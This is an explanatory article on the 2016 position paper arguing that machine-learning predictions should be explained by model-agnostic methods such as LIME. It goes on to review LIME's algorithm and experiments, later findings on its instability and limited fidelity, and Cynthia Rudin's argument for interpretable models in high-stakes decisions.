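# Carlos Guestrin's case for model-agnostic interpretability of machine learning (2016)

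## What did the 2016 paper argue, and against what?

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* is a short position paper by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, computer scientists then at the University of Washington. They presented it in New York on 23 June 2016, at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A machine learning model is a program that has learned from examples how to make predictions, and many of the most accurate models are too complex for anyone to follow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue that people who need to understand a prediction should get the explanation from a separate method, which feeds inputs to the model and observes its outputs. Designers can then choose whatever model predicts best and decide independently what kind of explanation to show and in what terms.

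The workshop on human interpretability covered both the design of interpretable models and the interpretation of opaque ones after the fact, according to ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016). The organisers, Kim, Malioutov and Varshney (2016), list 24 papers in *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, several of them on models simple enough to read, such as two-level Boolean rules. The position paper was therefore arguing against an approach that other participants were presenting at the same workshop.

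### The vocabulary, with one patient

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a longer paper by the same authors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced their explanation method, LIME. In one of its examples, a doctor enters a patient's symptoms into a model, which outputs "flu". The model is a *black box* to her if she can use it only through its inputs and outputs, because its workings are hidden or too complex to follow. An *interpretable model* is one she can read directly, such as a decision tree with three or four yes-or-no questions about symptoms. If she keeps the black box, she can still get a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after training. In this example, the explanation is a short list showing that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

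A *model-specific* method gets such a list from the model's internal parts, such as the splits in its decision trees or the gradients of a neural network (the rates at which the output changes with each input). A *model-agnostic* method just varies the inputs, for example by deleting the headache from the record, and measures how the predicted probability of flu changes. It works on any predictive model because they all have inputs and outputs.

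The doctor's list is a *local* explanation, because it concerns one prediction. A *global* explanation would cover the model's behaviour on all patients. Either can misdescribe the model. *Fidelity*, or faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. It is different from accuracy, because a faithful explanation of a bad model correctly describes bad reasoning. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that fidelity near one input does not imply fidelity on other inputs, since a feature that matters for this patient may hardly matter in general, and vice versa. They add that complete fidelity usually requires a complete description of the model, which the doctor could not read.

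### What the authors opposed, and whom they credited

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* calls the use of interpretable models the "prevailing solution" to the problem of explanation. Designers who follow it restrict themselves to models such as decision trees, rules and linear models with few features, and read the explanation off the model itself. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes the strictest version of the standard: a person should be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He doubted that decision trees and linear models automatically meet it. Guestrin and his coauthors object to requiring interpretable models, though they don't dispute that such models are useful.

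They credit several predecessors who had already treated models as black boxes. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented Trepan, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. Trepan generates artificial examples, has the network classify them, and uses the results to choose the tree's next question. It always extends the tree at the node with the most to gain, measured as the share of examples that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. Limiting each tree to 15 questions kept the results readable.

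Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Across four tasks, fidelity ranged from 85.7%, for recognising a type of DNA sequence called a promoter, to 95.9%, for congressional voting records. The promoter tree gave a different answer from the network on about one test example in seven. They also said that Trepan could extract trees from other opaque systems, because it uses the network only to answer queries.

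Trepan's tree describes the whole network at once. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained single predictions instead. Their explanation of the prediction at an input $x_0$ is the gradient of the predicted class probability at that point, $\nabla p(x)|_{x=x_0}$, which has one entry per feature. The entry's sign shows whether raising the feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly.

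Some classifiers output only a label, which leaves no probability to differentiate. For these, Baehrens and colleagues use the original classifier to label data, fit a smoother imitation to the labels, and take its gradients. They tried this on a set of 150 iris flowers, with a classifier that separates the species *versicolor* from two others. The explanations showed that *setosa* flowers have smaller petals than *versicolor*, and that *virginica* flowers have larger ones. A global ranking of features would have shown only that petal size matters, and such opposite effects can cancel in a global average.

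Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used perturbation, which means changing parts of the input. They started from a flaw in earlier methods that masked one feature at a time. For example, a model might compute OR, which is 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, masking either one leaves the result at 1, so those methods would wrongly score both as irrelevant.

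The remedy is to consider every subset of the features. If both inputs are unknown, the expected output is 3/4, because three of the four possible combinations give 1. Learning that either input is 1 raises the expectation to 1. Whichever input comes to light first therefore adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, and the average over the two orders gives each input 1/8. For $n$ features the contribution of feature $i$ is

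$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\Big[\Delta\big(P_i(O)\cup\{i\}\big)-\Delta\big(P_i(O)\big)\Big]$$

where $O$ runs over all orders in which the feature values could come to light, $P_i(O)$ is the set of features that precede $i$ in that order, and $\Delta(S)$ is the change in the expected prediction once the values in $S$ are known. This is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. The exact calculation takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate it by sampling.

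Each of these predecessors presented a method and listed generality as one of its merits. The position paper's contribution was to defend generality itself, using the authors' own method, LIME, as an illustration.

### Five arguments for keeping explanation and model apart

"Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning" opens by arguing for freedom in the choice of model. Its example is predicting the sentiment of a sentence, meaning whether the writer is pleased or displeased. A model simple enough for a person to understand as a whole is unlikely to do this well, so a designer who insists on one loses accuracy. Craven and Shavlik's results on heart-disease records give an idea of how much. Their network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, against 71.0% for a decision tree learned by the standard C4.5 algorithm.

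From the same figures, the loss in accuracy also seems to depend on how one builds the simple model. Trepan's tree for those records had fewer branching points than the C4.5 tree and reached 81.8% accuracy. A hospital could have used that tree instead of the network and lost under three percentage points. So a gap in accuracy between a black box and one interpretable model does not show that every interpretable model would do as badly.

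People also differ in how much explanation they can use. "Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning" cites two cases from the computer scientist Alex Freitas, in which one user felt overwhelmed by 41 rules and another analysed 29,050. No single set of rules suits both, but a designer who keeps the explanation separate from the model can give one user a handful of rules and the other thousands, or replace the rules with a list of weighted words, without changing the model's predictions.

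This freedom has its own drawback, a loss of fidelity to the model. Cutting an interpretable model from 29,050 rules to 41 produces a different, less accurate model, whereas cutting a separate explanation by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the explanation less faithful. "Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning" therefore makes flexibility of explanation depend explicitly on being able to measure fidelity, since otherwise nobody could tell when a shorter explanation had stopped describing the model.

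That condition is easy to meet for outputs. A tester can run the model and the explanation on the same examples and count the matches, as Craven and Shavlik did. It is harder to establish that the explanation names the features the model uses. If sneezing and headache nearly always occur together in the test records, an explanation based on headache can match the outputs of a model that uses only sneezing. The tester would have to try patients with only one of the symptoms, and the records may contain few of them.

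"Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning" next argues that an explanation need not use the model's own features. Its example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that encode how a word is used. Many language models work on these numbers, which mean nothing to a reader, so even a short linear model built on them would be unreadable. Lipton makes the compatible observation that a model's parts can be intelligible only if its inputs are. A model-agnostic method can still explain such a model by deleting a word from the sentence, running the whole system again, embeddings included, and reporting how removing that word changed the output.

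This seems the hardest of the five for a defender of interpretable models to answer, at least for text and images, where individual raw inputs rarely mean much. But an explanation works only if the chosen features can express what the model is doing. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation based only on which patches of the image are present or absent will miss the reason, because the tone is in every patch.

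The last two arguments are about working with more than one model. Teams often replace their models, and users who have learned to read a decision tree must start again if its successor is a linear model. If the explanation method is separate from the model, explanations can keep the same form when the model changes. A designer choosing between two models can also compare them more easily if both have the same type of explanation, in the same terms.

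Štrumbelj and Kononenko had made both points before 2016. They imagined a user whose model is replaced by a better one of another type, and who then has to take time to learn an unfamiliar explanation method. They also said that a general method could be used to compare different models on the same instance.

Switching models and comparing them both assume that the explanations are about equally faithful to the two models. If they are not, a change in the explanations may reflect the explanation method more than the models. An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that this is a real problem. They trained logistic regression and decision tree classifiers to use at most ten features for any one prediction, so they knew which features mattered and could check how many of them an explanation recovered.

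One black-box method they tested, a "greedy" procedure, removes the most influential features one at a time until the prediction changes. It did substantially worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing a single feature often leaves a tree's prediction the same (the "1 OR 1" problem). A designer who used this method to compare the two classifiers would have gotten a poor explanation of the tree and might well have blamed the tree rather than the method.

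LIME recovered over 90% of the true features for both classifiers, so the imbalance is not inevitable. But this could be checked only because both classifiers were themselves interpretable. With a real black box, nobody has the list of true features, so this check can't be used to confirm that a comparison is fair.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* directs all five of its arguments at interpretable models and hardly discusses model-specific post-hoc methods. These methods were not unusual at the time. The proceedings edited by Kim and colleagues include the paper *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko had observed in 2010 that most types of model already had their own explanation methods. The omission matters because the position paper claims both that explanations should be separate from the model and that the method that produces them should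 ignore the model's internal workings.

Freedom to choose a model mainly supports separating explanations from the model, since someone who explains a neural network through its gradients can also use as complex a network as the task demands. The ability to switch between models and compare them does count against model-specific methods, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used it to argue against them. A drawback of model-agnostic methods is that they give up information.

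Work by Baehrens and colleagues illustrates the loss. For Gaussian process classifiers, they could calculate the gradient directly from the model's formula. For classifiers that gave them only labels, they had to fit a second model to imitate the classifier, and they warned that this needs care when the inputs have many dimensions. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested a method of this kind on product reviews, with individual words as features, they judged its recall of the true features to be low, probably because the classifiers were hard to imitate. People without access to a model's internals must accept such losses. The model's developers can usually choose whether to use the internals, but the position paper gives them little help in deciding.

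### What the authors conceded

"Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning" acknowledges that understanding a model as a whole remains hard with its approach, because a very complex model may have no description that is both short and faithful everywhere. Collecting local explanations does not solve this, since they can conflict when a flexible model uses the same feature in different ways depending on the rest of the input.

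The iris flowers show how two correct explanations can conflict. Larger petals move the prediction towards *versicolor* for a *setosa* flower, but away from it for a *virginica* flower. A reader who had seen only one of these explanations would draw the wrong conclusion about the other flower.

Guestrin and his co-authors acknowledge that law or ethics may require an exact explanation in some fields, and that a black box may then be unacceptable. Lipton cites work by Goodman and Flaxman, presented at the same workshop, on European Union rules that would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. High average fidelity would not be enough in such a case, because a method with 95% fidelity still misdescribes the model for one person in twenty, and that person may be the one contesting the decision.

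They also concede that interpretable models are sometimes as accurate as black boxes, that people then prefer them for their transparency, and that even a less accurate one may be the right choice where interpretability matters most. This is a larger concession than it may seem, because where accuracy is equal, the argument from model flexibility no longer applies. The case then has to rest on the form of the explanations and the convenience of changing and comparing models. Those are real benefits, but a court or a hospital might give them up for an explanation that is exact by construction.

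Finally, the paper acknowledges that user feedback is harder to incorporate with model-agnostic explanations. An expert can change a rule-based model by deleting a bad rule, but deleting a line from a post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged. Someone has to translate the expert's objection into different features or training data, retrain the model, and check that the objectionable behaviour has gone.

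## How does LIME explain a model it cannot see inside, and how well did it work?

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* uses LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to show that its proposal can work in practice. LIME relies on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, collects the black box's outputs for them, and fits a small linear model to the results. This linear model is a surrogate for the black box, and its weights are the explanation.

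### The algorithm

Suppose someone wants to know why a classifier labelled a film review "positive". The classifier works on a representation $x$ of the review, perhaps a few hundred numbers from a word embedding. LIME describes the review by a string $x'$ of ones and zeros, with one digit for each word, where 1 means the word is present. Ribeiro and colleagues call this the interpretable representation. In an image, each digit stands for a superpixel, a patch of adjoining, similar pixels, and 0 means LIME has greyed the patch out.

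LIME then perturbs the review by randomly selecting how many words to keep and which ones, and deleting the rest. Each altered copy has its own string $z'$ and text $z$. LIME runs the classifier on $z$ and records $f(z)$, the predicted probability that the review is positive. This probability is the only information LIME gets from the classifier.

Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. The weight of a copy is

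$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original (cosine distance for text, straight-line distance for images). The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME then finds the explanation $\xi(x)$ by solving

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here $G$ is a family of possible explanations, such as linear models or decision trees, and $g$ is one member of it. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complex $g$ is, for example by the depth of a tree. The "arg min" is the $g$ that minimizes the sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega$.

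In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models, $g(z')=w\cdot z'$, and measured the mismatch by the weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

LIME sets $\Omega$ to infinity for any model with more than $K$ words, which forbids long explanations. Checking every set of $K$ words would take too long, so LIME selects the words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. It then fits the weights of the selected words by least squares.

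The position paper's three kinds of flexibility come from different parts of this formula. The model can be of any kind because the formula uses only the outputs of $f$. The designer controls the type and length of the explanation through $G$ and $\Omega$. Because $x'$ is separate from $x$, the explanation can use words even if the classifier uses embeddings.

In an article for the publisher O'Reilly, the three authors illustrate this with a photograph of a tree frog. Google's Inception network ranked "tree frog" as the most likely label, followed by "pool table" and "balloon". The authors used LIME's patches to make sense of "pool table", and remarked that the frog's hands and eyes look like billiard balls on a green background. This interpretation is plausible, but it is their own. LIME supplies only the patches and their weights, and doesn't test whether the resemblance explains the label.

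### A worked example: "This is not bad."

The position paper uses LIME to explain the prediction of an LSTM, a kind of neural network that processes a sentence word by word, for the sentence "This is not bad." Both "not" and "bad" got positive weights, although "bad" is usually a negative word. An example constructed here shows how this happens. Let $f$ be 1 if "not" and "bad" are both present and 0 otherwise, and ignore the other two words. Only four copies are possible, so LIME can use all of them. In the table, each copy's weight halves with each deleted word.

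| Words kept | Model's output $f$ | Unweighted fit | Weight of the copy | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.89 |
| "not" only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| "bad" only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.44 |

If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit gives each word a coefficient of 0.5, with an intercept (the constant term) of −0.25. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in $f$ that the fit accounts for, is 0.67. With the weights, each word's coefficient is 0.67, the intercept is −0.44 and $R^2$ rises to 0.80.

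The positive score for "bad" is correct in one sense, since deleting "bad" from this sentence lowers the output. But someone who takes the score to mean that "bad" counts in favour would expect "bad" alone to raise the output, and it doesn't. A linear explanation can't show that the words raise the output only together. A surrogate that also included the product of the two word indicators would reproduce $f$ exactly.

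The size of the scores also depends on how much each deletion reduces a copy's weight, a choice that has nothing to do with $f$. If each deletion multiplies the weight by $q$, each word's score is $1/(1+q)$, which is 0.5 when distance doesn't matter and approaches 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks. All of these scores are correct solutions of LIME's formula for the same model and the same sentence. The two words' ranking never changes here because they are symmetrical, but in a real model the ranking may change too.

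### What the 2016 experiments found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a few tasks, with classifiers that are small by today's standards. With classifiers trained on 1,600 reviews of books or DVDs, LIME found over 90% of the features known to matter, but this recall figure doesn't measure whether LIME gave those features the right weights.

They next simulated a user who decides which predictions to trust using only the explanations. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those features changed it. With LIME, the user removed the marked features from the surrogate and mistrusted the prediction if the surrogate's output changed.

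LIME's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 across four types of classifier and both sets of reviews. The gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues scored 81.7 to 94.3, the greedy method 45.0 to 58.1, and random features about 14. The greedy and random explanations have no weights, so the simulated user mistrusted every prediction whose explanation contained a marked feature. This stricter rule probably lowered their scores. The gradient method is the fairer comparison, and LIME beat it by only about two points on random forests (collections of decision trees).

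A method called "submodular pick" partly addresses the problem of understanding a model as a whole by selecting a few predictions for a person to inspect. It scores each word $j$ by $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|}$, where $w_{ij}$ is the word's weight in explanation $i$, and then chooses explanations that together cover as much of the total score as possible, counting each word once. Choosing them one at a time, always taking the one that adds most, guarantees at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible coverage. One simulation used pairs of random forests that did equally well on validation data but differed by at least five points on test data. LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest more often than the alternatives did.

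The experiments with people began with a flawed dataset of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, which classifiers can tell apart by incidental formatting. The word "Posting", which comes from message headers, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are about atheism. A classifier trained on the original posts got 94.0% of the test posts right, and another, trained after the authors had removed many such words, got 88.6%. On new web pages about the two subjects, the second classifier did better, getting 69.0% right compared with 57.3% for the first.

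Crowd workers without expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Test accuracy alone would have led them to the wrong one. They saw six words for each of at most six documents, and 100 workers took part in each condition. They did well with every kind of explanation, including the greedy one, and best with LIME and the submodular pick. So the result is stronger evidence for showing people explanations in general than for LIME in particular.

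Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words it should not use, and the authors then retrained it. In the first round, ten people each produced a new classifier. Five people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the resulting 50. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier. The workers removed about 200 words on average and raised accuracy on the web pages, which they had never seen. This is a modest form of the user feedback that the position paper calls difficult for model-agnostic explanations.

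In the best-known experiment, Guestrin and his colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They gave it 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to recognise snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, though hardly for most of it. The flaw was also very easy to show with patches of an image.

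With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes. They acknowledged another limit besides the sepia photographs that patches cannot explain, which is that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model on the altered copies and showing users the result. They described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise".

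### Unstable explanations

Later work weakened that confidence. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain one prediction of a random forest on breast cancer data 100 times, with 1,000 altered copies each time and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently. The other two varied from run to run, although the model and the patient stayed the same.

Using more copies makes LIME's explanations more repeatable but slower to produce. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes using LIME on pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the default of 5,000 copies, the explanations changed between runs. They became repeatable at around 50,000 copies, which raised the time for one report from a few seconds to a few minutes.

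A larger sample does not settle how wide the neighbourhood should be. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that the kernel should be narrow where a model is highly non-linear, but that it is hard to choose a sensible width without knowing the model's shape, and people use LIME because they don't know that shape.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, describe a simple model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative feature 6, features 3 and 4 have no influence, yet LIME struggles to tell which features matter. This is probably because feature 6 is positive in some of the altered copies, so the fit also reflects the other formula. Amoukou and Brunel find that LIME can credit irrelevant features even when the features are independent and the computation is exact, so this problem is separate from random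 variation.

The surrogate can also fail to match the prediction it is meant to explain. In the worked example, the model's output for the full sentence is 1, but the two fits give 0.75 and 0.89. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, tested for this on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with ten predictions from each, and LIME's surrogate differed from the model's output in all 160 cases. More samples do not fix this, because a straight-line fit gives up some accuracy on the prediction being explained to be more accurate elsewhere. The worked example has this gap even though it already uses every possible copy of the sentence.

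Koriche and colleagues propose linear explanations that must match the model exactly at the input. LIME sometimes had a lower average error over the altered copies, which they attribute to its not having to match the model at the input. Their own methods did better on a measure they call relevance error, which is how much the model's output varies among inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. They designed the methods to do well on that measure, so its importance is debatable. Requiring an exact match at the input is easier to defend, because a patient who asks about a prediction of 90% should not get an explanation that adds up to 80%.

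Another remedy is to replace LIME's straight line with a curve made of joined segments. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) does this and also changes how the method samples. On diabetes and wine data, the new surrogate followed three types of classifier more closely than LIME's did, and with less variation. LIME's formula allows this change because the designer can choose any family $G$ of surrogates, but the reader then has to understand where the curve bends as well as the weights.

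By 2025 there were so many remedies for LIME's problems that Knab, Marton and colleagues wrote *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) to classify nearly fifty of them. They divide LIME into four steps (making the features, sampling, fitting the surrogate and presenting the result) and sort the problems into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. These problems interact. For instance, taking more samples makes explanations more stable but slower to produce. About half of the variants had no public code, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. Practitioners can therefore see that many variants beat LIME on some measure, but they can seldom tell which variant is best.

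### Deletions that produce broken text

LIME deletes words at random, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier trained on normal sentences gives unreliable outputs for such fragments, and that a surrogate fitted to those outputs inherits the errors. Their method keeps LIME's random strings of ones and zeros but has a large language model fill the gaps, so that every altered copy is a fluent sentence. Half of the 20 copies are meant to keep the original label, and the other half to push the classifier towards a different one.

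The comparison covered 150 short texts, 50 each for sentiment, hate speech and grammatical acceptability. Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The methods were scored by ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that an explanation ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on sentiment, 0.627 on hate speech and 0.598 on grammatical acceptability, while the original LIME scored 0.510, 0.336 and 0.255.

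Mihaila and colleagues present this as greater fidelity, but the score measures agreement with people. If a classifier relies on the wrong words, a faithful explanation will include those words and score badly. The wolf classifier is an extreme case, since an explanation that pointed to the animal would have satisfied a human judge but misdescribed the model. The language model may also influence which words appear to matter, because the method preferentially replaces words such as strong expressions of sentiment. If broken text carried no information, LIME should score about 0.5. Its score of 0.255 means that it ranked the marked words below the others quite systematically, which fragments alone do not obviously explain. The objection to broken text is sound, but these scores don't show how much fidelity LIME loses by using it.

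### Patches that hide what the model uses

LIME's results on images depend heavily on how one divides the picture. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained an image classifier on scanned documents and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with plain grids and with boxes that character-recognition software drew around the text. They measured agreement between repeated runs by rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. For the insertion score, they restored regions to a blank image in order of importance and tracked the classifier's confidence, so a higher score means the explanation found regions that matter to the classifier.

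| Regions | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ of the surrogate | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

The plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text, was the most stable. Adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them less stable than SLIC. Stability therefore seems to depend largely on having few regions, which leaves fewer weights to estimate from the same number of samples. Meaningful regions matter more for finding what the classifier uses, and the text boxes did best at this. Even so, their surrogate left over 40% of the variation in the classifier's output unexplained.

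The choice of regions also determined whether an analyst could discover a known flaw. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier researchers had found that classifiers use them. In a sample of 60 documents, the explanations based on text boxes ranked the code first in 15. For those 15, the explanations based on SLIC ranked the code among the top five regions only five times, and the code's average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC tends to merge the small code with the surrounding background.

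LIME found the snow behind the wolves because snow fills whole patches. With the standard patches, an analyst could have examined most of those 15 documents without suspecting the codes. Telnoff and colleagues chose better regions because they knew how documents are laid out, which is knowledge the method does not provide.

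## Are black boxes needed, and can outside explanations of them be trusted?

The case for model-agnostic explanation assumes that people often need black boxes. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects that assumption for decisions such as those about bail and medical treatment in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily less interpretable. She also argues that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. If she is right only about the explanations, people who do need a black box have no good way to understand it.

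### Does accuracy require a black box?

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past offences. She says neural networks and random forests often do no better than much simpler models once someone has prepared such features well.

Her own experience came from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The records included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors and false assumptions in the data, and then reprocessing the data. The most accurate predictors it found were sparse models, which use few features. Post-hoc explanations can also help people make such corrections. Crowd workers,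 for example, used LIME to remove misleading words from the newsgroup classifier. The project is therefore better evidence for the value of understanding a model than for any particular method of interpretation.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts arrest within two years for just three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and anyone with more than three past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

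CORELS looks for the list of rules $f$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies example } i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a further rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The formula resembles LIME's, but CORELS fits its rules to what actually happened, not to a black box's outputs, and then uses them to predict.

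Older algorithms such as C4.5 choose one condition at a time and never reconsider the whole model. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. This may partly explain why C4.5's tree did so much worse than Craven and Shavlik's network on heart disease.

Matching COMPAS with three rules shows that courts could do without this product, but not that three rules can match a complex learned model. By Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and it is a black box only because its owner has not published it. A 2018 competition on credit data is a better test. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, yet Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and her own team won a prize with one.

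Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. Many different models can usually fit a limited dataset with almost equal accuracy, and the larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. She argues only that a readable model probably exists, and acknowledges that finding it can be computationally hard and take expert work.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded in their 2016 position paper that interpretable models are sometimes as accurate as black boxes, including those built on a few carefully engineered features. The remaining dispute is over how often this happens. They took their examples from text, images and audio, and argued that the size of the vocabulary alone prevents a short set of rules from predicting sentiment accurately. Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech.

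For images, she describes neural networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images. One identifies a sparrow by how similar its head, throat and feathers are to stored examples. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can easily follow how the network weighs the similarities, but most of it is still an ordinary deep network, and a person can't read how it turns pixels into something it can compare.

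### What newer comparisons show

The dispute has continued. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still presents the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as a general trend. Several recent studies offer evidence, though some don't test the question they seem to answer.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets. All 16 were interpretable methods, so the study can't show how much accuracy one gives up by avoiding black boxes, but it does show that the choice among interpretable models matters. On regression, symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, did best, while linear models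 did worst. Comparing a black box only with linear regression would therefore tend to overstate how much accuracy one loses by choosing an interpretable model.

Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, discuss two studies that did include black boxes. In 2011 Johansson and colleagues compared them with interpretable methods on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, and the best interpretable method trailed random forests in accuracy by an average of just under 5%. In 2022 Bell and colleagues studied public policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which they measured partly by whether people could predict a model's output. They also found that the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain, which poses a problem for Rudin's argument.

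Two studies give only weak support for a general conclusion. Garouani and colleagues' own experiments don't add to that support, because they compared neural networks with and without built-in rules. On census data, correct rules raised accuracy from 85.52% to 85.85%. The researchers used a post-hoc explanation method to see what the rules had changed.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares EBMs with LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular methods that combine many decision trees, using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On 24 real-world datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080, with XGBoost within 0.0001 of the EBM. On 16 synthetic datasets, the EBM led. The paper's own, more compact models trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014 AUC on average.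 So among interpretable models, those short enough to take in at a glance may be less accurate than those that someone can inspect curve by curve.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models such as EBMs lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many features in combination, though they remain competitive on small tables. One remedy is to add terms for the combinations that matter. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to find them. With four such terms, an EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection of regression datasets, although the paper describes its method as only narrowing the gap to black boxes.

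The evidence least favourable to Rudin comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. Combining models gave the best results, and pretrained neural networks dominated on small datasets. These networks have improved greatly since Rudin wrote that no algorithm clearly dominates on structured data. However, the benchmark ranks models by Elo rating, which counts wins and ignores their margin. A model that is slightly better on almost every dataset gets a high rating, but a hospital might still prefer to give up that slight advantage for an interpretable model.

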